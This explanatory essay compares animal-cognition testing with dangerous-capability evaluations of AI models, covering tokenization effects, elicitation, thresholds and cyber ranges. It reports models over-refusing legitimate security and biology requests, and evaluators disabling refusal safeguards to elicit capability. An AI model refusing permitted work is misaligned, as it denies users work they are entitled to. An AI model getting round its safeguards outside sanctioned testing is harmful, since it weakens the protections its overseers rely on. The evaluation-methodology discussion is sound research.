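# Species-Fair Testing and the Measurement of Dangerous AI Capabilities

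## What is a species-fair test?

A test of an ability is species-fair if its result does not depend on obstacles that are unrelated to that ability and hinder one kind of subject more than another. The idea comes from psychologists who study animals and infants. These subjects cannot explain themselves, so when one fails a task, the researcher has to work out whether it lacks the ability or whether something else about the task stopped it. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem. Many tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use formats designed for people, and language models are very different from people. The problem has practical consequences when a test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, because companies and governments use the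 results to decide how tightly to guard a model.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish a subject's performance, which is what it does on a given test, from its competence, the underlying ability that the test should reveal. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Fluent speakers make mistakes, and a theory of what they know has to allow for that. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with clauses nested three deep because their working memory is limited. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin does lack the relevant knowledge, but to an observer the two kinds of failure look alike.

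Research on infants shows how to tell the difference. Babies drop their favourite toys without apparent concern, but this may be because they have little control of their hands, even if they know that unsupported objects fall. So researchers measured looking instead, which babies can manage. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing underneath. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating object, as if it had violated an expectation. Firestone cites this result from a 1993 paper by Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon on infants aged four and a half months, and concludes that infants knew about gravity all along. The looking measure needs checks of its own, since infants may have stared longer merely because the floating object was an odder sight. Still, the two observations differed because the measure changed, not because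 the babies did.

### Auxiliary factors and fair comparison

Hand control in that example is an auxiliary factor, meaning anything other than the tested ability that affects the result. (Firestone's term is "performance constraint", and the comparative psychologist Euan Macphail wrote of "contextual variables".) Memory, eyesight, motivation, understanding of the instructions and the means of giving an answer can all be auxiliary factors. Every test has some. They become a problem when one of them affects one kind of subject more than another, because a comparison between the two then partly measures the auxiliary factor.

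In a species-fair comparison, success or failure does not depend on such obstacles. Firestone credits the notion to a 1997 book by the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff. Giving every candidate the same test can be unfair in this sense. If an arithmetic exam is printed in tiny type, candidates with poor eyesight may fail it even though they can do the arithmetic.

A language model can fail a test because of how it reads text, even if it has the ability being tested. Models read text in chunks called tokens, which often merge several characters into one unit. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, point out that a model may take in "100" as a single symbol, which causes trouble when it has to add very large numbers. Its sums improve greatly when testers reduce this tokenization problem, so someone who saw only the wrong sums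 might have decided that the model could not add.

People who build AI tests have separately arrived at a similar demand. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists, among the conditions for a valid test, a stable environment that is "fair" to the AI system on a common-sense reading of the task. A subject can still fail a fair test. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because his vocal tract was unsuited to speech, but he never acquired its grammar. Such a failure is more informative than failure on an unfair test because it has fewer alternative explanations.

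### Two kinds of error

A test can mislead by missing an ability that is present (a false negative) or by indicating an ability that is absent (a false positive).

| | The subject passes | The subject fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability present** | Correct result | False negative: something else got in the way, like the baby's weak grip |
| **Ability absent** | False positive: something else did the work, like a student's memory of the answer key | Correct result |

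The researcher sees only the column and has to infer the row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* links false positives in animal research to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human qualities into other creatures, and false negatives to anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are special. It also notes that when an animal fails a test, a researcher may give up the hypothesis or blame the design of the experiment, and cannot tell from the failure alone which is right.

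The same applies to machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on AI model evaluation, notes that models can succeed at a task without the ability it is meant to test, and can fail because of the task's incidental difficulties. It gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics and tests it on 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers. The score shows only how the model did on those problems, with that wording and that way of collecting answers. Concluding that the model can do mathematics requires further argument.

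### What a dangerous-capability evaluation tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm. The standard subjects are chemical and biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Evaluators also test how much AI research a model could do on its own, since a model that can improve its successors might speed up development beyond what people can supervise. Most large assessments combine several test formats.

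Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. Experts write questions about, say, laboratory procedures, and the model picks an option or writes a free answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its practice in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. AISI has another language model grade the free answers against an expert's marking scheme, and it calibrates the grader against human experts' scores. Question sets cover many topics quickly, but they don't resemble how anyone uses a model in real life, and AISI warned against drawing strong claims from them alone.

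In hacking exercises, the model has to act. In a "capture the flag" challenge, it must get to a piece of text (the flag) stored somewhere in a computer system. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model must break into a simulated network over many steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest range the institute had built by December 2026. Its designers gave the network strong security controls and did not deliberately plant a way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they wanted to see whether models could discover and exploit a path by themselves. Two OpenAI models got through in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

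Long agent tasks extend this to other kinds of work. An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps, using software called a scaffold that gives it tools and memory. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. One task required open-ended research and a written report, and another was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR had ten working days of access. It based its judgement mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard test sets), a questionnaire and an interview, along with background evidence on earlier models. Its own tests supplemented this evidence.

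Studies with human participants measure what people can do with the model's help. Typically one group works with the AI system and another with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive. Safety researchers use the term "uplift" for an increase in what people can do because they have the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as its main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence may not show. In red teaming, specialists probe a model freely for weaknesses or for dangerous help. In April 2026, Anthropic reported expert red teaming, automated tests and two uplift trials for its Claude Mythos Preview, one trial on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biology scenario.

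### From results to safeguards

Developers tie these tests to thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on such evaluations. These decisions also depend on judgement, but the tests can still have large effects.

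OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the sequence. The company's rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this level out, based on early results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes: a perfect score on a public test of attack-building, a further test on 20 recent browser flaws because those in the public test might have been in the model's training data, and sessions in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser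 and operating system. OpenAI then declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its defences.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model between the two. Anthropic judged that the model fell below the higher threshold because persistent weaknesses would limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. This decision about a dangerous ability therefore depends on the assumption that the observed failures reflect what the model cannot do.

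Developers can also use results to decide who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Governments use results to warn the public. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that after AISI's December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

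### Elicitation and latent capability

A model's first attempt at a task is rarely its best. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, more computation or further training. AISI's list of methods includes rewording the input, adjusting how predictable the output is, building a better scaffold, and bypassing the safeguards that make a model refuse. The institute ran the Zero Energy test with cyber safeguards disabled because a refusal would not have shown how skilled the model was. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under the conditions testers tried first.

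Elicitation helps a model show what it can do, roughly as the puppet show did for the infants. The parallel is weakest for further training, since enough of it would create a new ability instead of revealing an existing one. Testers can also fool themselves by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for each.

A capability score therefore means little without an account of the effort made to elicit the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Careful evaluators hedge their negative findings for this reason. In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

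### What each error costs

A false negative on an ordinary benchmark does modest damage. If a model looks worse at accounting than it is, some customers choose a rival, and the developer has good reason to find out what went wrong. But a developer has little reason to question a low score on a test for a dangerous capability, because that score permits a quicker release with lighter safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm can lose market share if it delays for extra testing.

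People who might misuse the model can keep trying after the testers have stopped. They can write better prompts and scaffolds, and one success may be enough for them. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot take it back. In the system that AISI described, quick automated tests came first, and worrying results triggered slower, more thorough ones. A false negative in the quick tests can therefore prevent the later tests that would have corrected it. AISI listed as an open question how far the quick tests could replace the thorough ones.

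False alarms also do harm. Safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, who often ask for the same things as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests related to advanced security work, while a version offered to vetted defenders answered 95%. In biology, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocks on the model by about 85% because too many harmless requests were being stopped. These restrictions may have been justified, since the developers had judged the models capable, but a false positive imposes the same restrictions on defenders and researchers when there is no danger to justify them. It can also delay a useful product, and it makes the next warning easier to ignore.

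### Two ways for a human format to go wrong

Exams work for people partly because human abilities go together. Someone who can answer hard questions about growing viruses has probably worked in a laboratory and can probably do much that the exam didn't cover. Examiners can also assume that this person can read the page, hold a pen and remember the instructions. They can't assume that a language model has either the related skills or the basic abilities needed to take the test.

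A model may have a dangerous ability but fail the test because it struggles with something people find trivial, such as operating a program through screenshots. Or it may reach the right answer in a way that tells us little about its related abilities. Bengio and colleagues observe that multiple-choice formats often let models reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Voudouris and colleagues warn of both errors whenever researchers apply methods from human psychology to AI. Both can occur in a single assessment. If its questions overstate a model's knowledge of biology and a clumsy scaffold hides the model's skill at hacking, the average of the two scores would be no more accurate than either.

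## How did unsuitable tests mislead researchers about animals?

Psychologists have set problems for animals for more than a century and compared species by which ones solve them. Some of the failures they recorded were caused by the test, and the animal succeeded once researchers raised a string or let it compete for its food. In one comparison, a small reef fish did better than chimpanzees. In other cases, the animal still failed after researchers removed the obvious obstacle.

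### Containers, strings and sticks

Object permanence is the ability to keep track of things that have gone out of sight. In one standard test, an experimenter puts a treat in a small container, carries the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows that the container is empty. A subject that can work out the unseen transfer should look behind the screen. Dogs often don't, and early researchers concluded that they could not track hidden objects. As Voudouris and colleagues recount, later work found that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the treat. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. A dog might still keep track of a hidden object without being able to infer a movement it never saw, but failure on the container test was poor evidence that dogs could not track hidden objects in general.

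Gibbons did badly at pulling in food tied to strings because the test did not suit their hands. Experimenters had laid the strings flat on the ground within reach. Gibbons swing through trees, and their long, hooked fingers and short thumbs are poor at picking a thin object off a flat surface. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, where gibbons could grasp them easily, and the animals soon solved the problems. They still had to understand how the string connected to the food, which was what the test was meant to measure.

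Elephants have large brains and often use tools, mostly to care for their skin. Yet they had done poorly on problems that call for a sudden solution instead of trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) began with the usual kind of test. They put fruit outside the bars of an indoor enclosure at the National Zoo in Washington and gave three elephants bamboo sticks to reach it with. None of them tried, though they scratched themselves with the sticks, hit the walls and pried at the doors.

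The researchers then moved outdoors and hung branches baited with fruit from a cable, too high to reach. They left sticks in the yard again, along with a large plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, and an aluminium tub for the two adult females. Both objects could support an elephant's front feet. Kandula never used the sticks to get food. In his seventh session he rolled the cube under a branch, stood on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times to reach food or other things. He found the cube when the researchers hid it in a walled passage, and when they replaced it with a tractor tyre, he stood on the tyre.

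Foerder and colleagues think that a stick is the wrong tool for an elephant because an elephant finds food by smelling and touching it with the tip of its trunk, which curls back when it grips a stick. Standing on a cube brings the trunk closer to the food and leaves it free to smell and touch. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because moving outdoors also removed the bars and Kandula had played with the cube before. The two females reached for the food throughout 28 sessions and never moved the tub, although keepers had trained them to push large objects and to stand on the tub. One success shows that an elephant can solve such a problem, but it is little evidence of how many can.

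### Begging and competing

Testing what a chimpanzee knows about what others can see is harder. In a well-known series of experiments from the 1990s, a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see it. According to Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, the chimpanzees preferred a person facing them to one with their back turned, but they did not avoid a person with a bucket over their head. It looked as if they had learned to beg from the front of a body and had no concept of seeing.

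Fieldworkers had a different impression, because they had watched wild primates apparently deceive one another. According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), researchers eventually noticed that almost all the laboratory tests with negative results required the animal to communicate cooperatively with a human, for example by following a pointing finger or asking for food. Many of the promising field reports instead involved competition with other members of the same species (conspecifics).

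So the next experiments had chimpanzees compete. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The dominant took almost all the food it could see and reach. But when a barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate, the subordinate often got some food.

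The subordinate might have produced this result by waiting to see which piece the dominant went for and then taking the other. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* reports a control condition designed to rule this out, in which the experimenters gave subordinates a small head start and made them choose before the dominant entered. The subordinates still preferred the food that only they could see.

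Another possible explanation was that a nervous animal prefers to eat beside a barrier, whatever its rival can see. The 2001 experiments help test this because all the food lay behind barriers on the subordinate's side, and the trials differed in whether the dominant had watched the experimenter hide it. Subordinates approached more readily when the dominant had not watched.

The competition test used a chimpanzee partner instead of a person, gave the animal a rival to outwit, and had no buckets. Hare and colleagues (2006) count natural competition and the absence of arbitrary cues such as masks as part of the right context. Although the experiments don't show which change mattered most, they do show that the begging test could not support the conclusion that chimpanzees know nothing about what others see.

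### A fish that outperformed apes

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that feed on the parasites and mucus of other fish, called "clients", that come to them for cleaning. A wrasse has more than 2,000 such encounters a day. Clients that live nearby will wait their turn, but visitors leave for another cleaner if they aren't served immediately. A wrasse that serves the visitor first can feed on both.

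In *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012) turned this situation into a choice between two plates. The plates looked different but held equal amounts of the same food. If the animal ate from the "permanent" plate first, the experimenter pulled the other plate away. If it ate from the "ephemeral" plate first, the permanent one stayed and the animal could eat from both. The animal therefore gets the most food by always starting with the ephemeral plate. This is hard to discover because the first bite is the same either way.

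Each animal had ten sessions of ten trials. It counted as having learned if it chose correctly in at least nine of ten trials in one session, eight of ten in two sessions or seven of ten in three. Primates that failed then got altered versions of the task. Finally, the experimenters swapped the roles of the two plates and gave successful animals another 100 trials to change their preference.

| Group | Learned within 100 trials | Learned after changes to the task | Relearned after the swap |
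|---|---|---|---|
| Adult wrasse | 6 of 6 | not needed | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile wrasse | 1 of 7 | not tried | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The first column shows poor results for the primates under a 100-trial limit that was based on the fish's performance. The researchers tested the adult wrasse first, saw that all six learned within 100 trials, and held all the other animals to the same number, so slower learners counted as failures. By the last column, the capuchins did as well as the wrasse.

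Salwiczek and colleagues argued that the adult wrasse already had a rule for this kind of choice, learned on the reef, rather than concluding that wrasse are cleverer than apes. They suggested that the adults may have treated the plates as clients. When a plate came back after an experimenter had removed it, the fish stroked it, as they do to make a client stay. Juveniles rarely have to choose between a visitor and a resident, which would explain why only one of them learned. The researchers also tested a related species, *Labroides bicolor*, that roams the reef and can follow a departing client. One fish failed to learn in 200 trials, and another learned in 70 but could not reverse its preference. This result fits the explanation, but two fish are a very small sample.

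The wrasse have failed some tests too. *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* reports that they did not get past the first stages of tests of visual and spatial working memory. Here again, it is unclear whether the fault lay with the fish or with the tests.

### What happened when researchers changed the task

Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016), in *Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates*, suspected that the monkeys were attending to the wrong cue. A foraging monkey chooses a piece of food, and the colour of the surface underneath seldom matters. The researchers made two new versions of the task. In one, the plates were identical and the food itself differed in colour. In the other, they hid the food, because primates find it hard to hold back from food they can see. The capuchins improved on both new versions, while the wrasse did equally well on every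 version.

These results fit the idea that the original plates were an unfair obstacle for the monkeys. The rule for earning the second piece of food stayed the same, and the fish's results did not change. Plate colour was an auxiliary factor that hindered the monkeys but made no difference to the wrasse. If both species had improved equally, the new versions might simply have been easier.

In another version, capuchins used a joystick to choose between symbols on a screen, and again they learned to take the ephemeral option first. *Capuchin monkeys' ability to choose beneficial options is inhibited by added complexity* (Babb, Prétôt and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles this version removes. The monkeys see no food and cannot grab at two pieces at once. No experimenter is there to distract them or accidentally give away the answer, as the owner of the counting horse Clever Hans did.

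Babb and colleagues repeated the joystick task with 17 capuchins. By the last 40 trials that offered the original choice, seven monkeys preferred the ephemeral option and four preferred the permanent one. When the researchers mixed in trials with two ephemeral or two permanent options, no monkey preferred the ephemeral option in the original choice, and 12 preferred the permanent one. Practice on the simple version did not protect them, and eight of the 17 had also taken part in the earlier joystick study. The capuchins did succeed, but their success depended on the version of the task. Someone who had seen only the improved version might have credited them with a more general skill than they had.

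The adaptations did not help other primates consistently. In *Comparative performance of orangutans (Pongo spp.), gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla), and drills*, Prétôt, Mickelberg and colleagues (2021) tested three more species with the coloured food and the hidden food. Orang-utans improved with coloured food but not with hidden food. A few gorillas succeeded, but no drills (large African monkeys) did. These failures are hard to interpret because the animals had different amounts of experience with cognitive tests and the procedures could not be identical across sites.

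In *Can Grey Parrots (Psittacus erithacus) Succeed on a "Complex" Foraging Task*, Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2014) tested three parrots, which did about as well as the wrasse. They learned in fewer than 30 trials, according to the website of Lafeber, a maker of bird food. Parrots arguably live more like primates than like fish, so their success counts against the idea that only an animal with a cleaner's habits can solve the task quickly. Pepperberg and Hartsfield suggested a simpler explanation, that fish and parrots have to pick one plate because they choose with their mouths, while a primate has two hands and may reach for both.

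Pigeons choose with their beaks, so they were a good test of that idea. In *The Ephemeral Reward Task*, Zentall, Case and colleagues (2018) report that pigeons not only failed but came to prefer the permanent option, and that 400 trials of training did not correct this. The reason may be that the permanent colour was rewarded more often. Suppose a pigeon starts once with each colour. If it starts with the ephemeral colour, it gets one reward from each. If it starts with the permanent colour, it gets a reward from that colour only. It has then been rewarded twice for the permanent colour and once for the ephemeral colour. The researchers tested this explanation by turning the remaining light white after a correct first choice, so that the extra reward no longer came from the permanent colour. The pigeons stopped preferring the permanent option, but they still did not learn to prefer the ephemeral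 one.

Pigeons finally learned the task when Zentall and colleagues made them wait 20 seconds between choosing and getting the first reward. By 400 trials, these birds chose correctly 90% of the time. A comparison group that waited 20 seconds before the choice never learned to prefer the ephemeral option, so the longer trial alone was not responsible. Rats, which had failed in more than 800 trials without the delay, also learned with it. The researchers think the animals had been choosing impulsively to get immediate food, and that the wait let them connect their choice with both rewards.

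Whether the delay makes the test fairer depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the aim is to learn whether a pigeon can connect a choice with a later reward, impulsiveness is an auxiliary factor and removing it is right. But if the aim is to see how well pigeons choose when food is right in front of them, impulsiveness is part of what the test should measure, and the delay removes it. Mueller, Peng and Zentall (2023) note that people also struggle with this task, but research on them has found no link between impulsiveness and poor choices, so the two species may fail it for different reasons.

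### Identical conditions and systematic variation

In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman argued that researchers often cannot make a comparison between species fair by treating them all exactly alike, an approach he called control by equation. The same conditions can affect different species differently. A rat and a fish that have both gone a day without food are not equally hungry, and nobody knows how many hours without food would make them so.

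Bitterman's alternative was control by systematic variation, which means changing auxiliary factors one after another to see whether a failure persists. One of his examples was repeated reversal, in which an animal learns which of two signals brings food and the experimenter then swaps them again and again. Rats learned faster over successive swaps, but Bitterman's fish did not. A critic could say that the fish were less hungry. If that explains the failure, fish should improve at some level of hunger, so an experimenter can test them at many levels. If none of them improves, hunger is not the explanation, and the experimenter can move on to the size of the reward or the time between trials.

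The wrasse experiment shows why testing every species under identical conditions fails in practice. In the first capuchin tests, the researchers waited 15 minutes between trials, as they had with the adult fish, and no monkey did better than chance. They later shortened the wait to five minutes. The apes would not tolerate even five minutes. They left the testing area and refused to come back, so the researchers cut the interval to 90 seconds. A 15-minute wait for every species would have looked fair, but the test would largely have measured the apes' patience.

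Differences between the animals' bodies caused similar problems. The fish swam to a plate and fed with their mouths, while the primates reached through a barrier. The capuchins could grab both pieces of food together until the researchers built two linked doors, one of which closed when the other opened. When species differ this much, Salwiczek and colleagues write, "identical procedures may be difficult or impossible". They recommend trying several procedures, even if that means some differences in method. They also point out that they had adjusted details such as tray colour and timing for the primates and not for the fish, so these probably don't explain the fish's lead. This is a fair defence of the details, but it doesn't cover the task itself, which was based on the life of a fish.

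Systematic variation has weaknesses too. It is slow, and researchers seldom manage to change one thing at a time. The capuchins got shorter waits, a divider between the plates and better-hidden trays, but by then they had also had 100 or more additional trials, so practice alone may account for some of their improvement. Researchers also cannot try every condition. Experimenters later found conditions in which fish did improve over repeated reversals. Macphail even proposed, as a null hypothesis, that vertebrates other than humans do not differ from one another in intellect.

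### Nim and the limits of accommodation

In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues began teaching a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language instead of speech. Nim lived with a human family, and his teachers instructed him much as they would a child learning to sign. He learned signs but never mastered their grammar.

Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but Firestone notes that Nim's vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience. Terrace studied video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what a teacher had just signed.

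Nim's failure did not settle whether chimpanzees can learn language. Signing removed the need to speak, but critics pointed to other obstacles. Nim had dozens of teachers over a few years, which is not how children learn a language. Firestone is suitably cautious, concluding that after the change of method we may feel safer in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nim's case also tempers enthusiasm for adapted tests by showing that they do not always produce a success. If they did, one might suspect that the successes came from the adaptations rather than from the animals' abilities.

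### Obstacles and remedies

A common precaution in these experiments is pre-training, which teaches the subject to handle the equipment or the format before the real test begins. The wrasse first learned to feed from plain grey plates, and the capuchins already knew how to use a joystick. Pre-training must not teach the solution itself. Kandula's keepers had taught him to stand on a tub, but nobody had taught him to move an object, climb on it and reach for food, so that sequence could count as his own solution.

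The other precaution is an easy control task, which has the same format as the real test but does not require the ability in question. If an animal fails the control, its failure on the real test is not evidence that it lacks the ability. Foerder and colleagues began their early sessions with a branch the elephants could reach. An elephant that took it was evidently hungry enough to try and knew how to get food off the cable. In the begging experiments, the front-or-back choice served a similar purpose, since it showed that chimpanzees had at least some understanding of whom they could beg from.

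Familiarity with a test's materials can hinder an animal as well as help it. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011) put a peanut at the bottom of a tube, and apes could get it by adding water until it floated up. No chimpanzee or gorilla in the first group solved the task, but a fifth of the chimpanzees in another population did. The researchers suspected functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing a new use for something familiar. The first group may have thought of the water only as something to drink, and pre-training with the water for its usual purpose could have made this worse.

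The main obstacles and the remedies researchers used or proposed are these:

| Obstacle | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Capuchins had to notice the colour of a plate, and dogs watched the container instead of the treat | Put the cue where the species naturally looks, and remove distractions |
| Response | Gibbons could not pick up flat strings, elephants' trunks were busy holding sticks, and pigeons pecked too hastily | Choose an action that suits the body, and add a delay if haste is not part of what the test measures |
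| Motivation | Apes walked away during long waits, and chimpanzees did better when they had a rival to outwit | Shorten the waits, offer a reason to try, and use an easy control task to check that the animal wants the reward |
| Familiarity | Young wrasse had seldom faced the choice, and some apes may have known water only as a drink | Pre-train with the equipment, compare animals with different experience, and try unfamiliar objects where habit gets in the way |
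| Instructions | Nobody could tell the animals which feature of the plates mattered or that a second reward was possible | Teach the format through simpler trials, allow more practice, and use an easy control task to check that the animal has understood |

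## How can the format of a question hide what a model can do?

The simplest way to test a language model is to give it a written question and read the answer. The model uses no tools and takes no long series of actions. Even so, models have failed such tests because of how software split the question into symbols, what form the answer had to take, or how much they could write before answering. Other failures remained after researchers removed the suspected obstacle.

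### Tokens and arithmetic

Before a model processes a question, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters, finds the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until it has as many tokens as the developer wants. This method doesn't account for how numbers work, so it may create a token for 710 but not for 711.

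This makes some tasks harder for models than for people. Anyone who can read can sort a list of words by their second letter, because they can see the letter on the page. A model may receive the whole word as one symbol, so it must have learned separately which letters the symbol stands for. Models sort better when the tester splits the words into letters.

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) measured how tokenization affects addition in versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023. The tokenizer for these models cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The number 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 became 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, became 118, 315 and 36. The last group holds only the units in the two numbers being added, but the tens and units in the answer, so the groups do not line up. Writing the numbers with commas,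 as in 8,302,080, makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right, so the groups line up.

With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy on 90 random problems rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's rose from 84.4% to 98.9%. Singh and Strouse tested whether commas helped merely because people often write numbers that way, and found that unusual separators such as # and $ worked about as well. Adding spaces around the plus sign or putting separators in the wrong places also lengthens the input, which gives a model more computation, but neither change produced the improvement.

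The errors also suggested that the grouping was the cause. When the answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right without separators. In almost all the rest, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Having more carries makes a sum harder for people, but it made little difference to GPT-3.5. When worked examples led the model to copy out the sum with commas before solving it, it did nearly as well as when the tester supplied the commas.

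These scores don't show how well 2026 models add. The effect was weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 version, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo that November. By early 2024 most leading models used a separate token for each digit, which removes the misalignment. The experiment is still a good example of a false negative with a known cause, because the researchers could produce or remove the failure without changing the sum.

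### Task demands

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2025) sort the auxiliary factors that affect language models into three kinds: task demands, limits on computation at test time, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. A task demand is something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. It counts as an auxiliary factor only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from that ability.

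Testers can check a language model's grammar in two ways. To learn whether a model distinguishes "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs", they can ask which sentence is more grammatical and have the model answer 1 or 2. They can also check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. They calculate this from the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The second method is a little like timing an infant's gaze, since the subject doesn't have to understand any instructions.

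*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it directly. It tested 13 openly available models from 2023 and early 2024, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Reading probabilities generally gave better results than asking, though the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. Some of the smaller models did little better than guessing when asked directly, yet assigned higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training on predicting the last word of a passage. Again, they could detect the ability earlier by reading probabilities than by asking.

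They also compared writing an answer freely with choosing one from a list, using one set of digit-pattern problems and one of trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The right answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting. Models did better with a list, and again the gap tended to be larger for smaller models, though this trend was not statistically significant for the trick questions.

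Comparing scores on listed answers with scores on written ones gives weaker evidence of hidden ability than the grammar test does. Guessing earns some points when the answers are listed but almost none when the model has to write its own, so a weak model would show a large gap even if it had no hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% in both formats.

Hu and Frank's results suggest that large models should cope better with instructions, but they do not show that the leading models of 2026 are free of such effects. The method is also hard to repeat on commercial models because it requires the models' probabilities, and Hu and Frank could not include models whose developers withheld them.

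A comparison is also unfair if people get help with a task demand and models do not. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the farmer that the neighbours know owns are barking." The hard part is matching "are" with "dogs" across the words in between. But Millière and Rathkopf recount that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

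In 2023 Andrew Lampinen repeated the test after putting a few example sentences in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than the ones people had been given. The examples are unlikely to have taught the models English agreement from scratch, and the people had practised too. The original result was therefore not good evidence of a human advantage. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

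### Limits on computation

A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a question that requires an immediate answer forces it to solve the whole problem in a single pass through its network. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems this way. When the model writes out its reasoning first, it can use each intermediate result in the next step.

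Written reasoning changes both the wording and the amount of computation, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model in 2025 that separates the two, because it can run part of its network repeatedly before producing a word, without writing anything down. In one problem, someone making lamps puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. With the question unchanged, the model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

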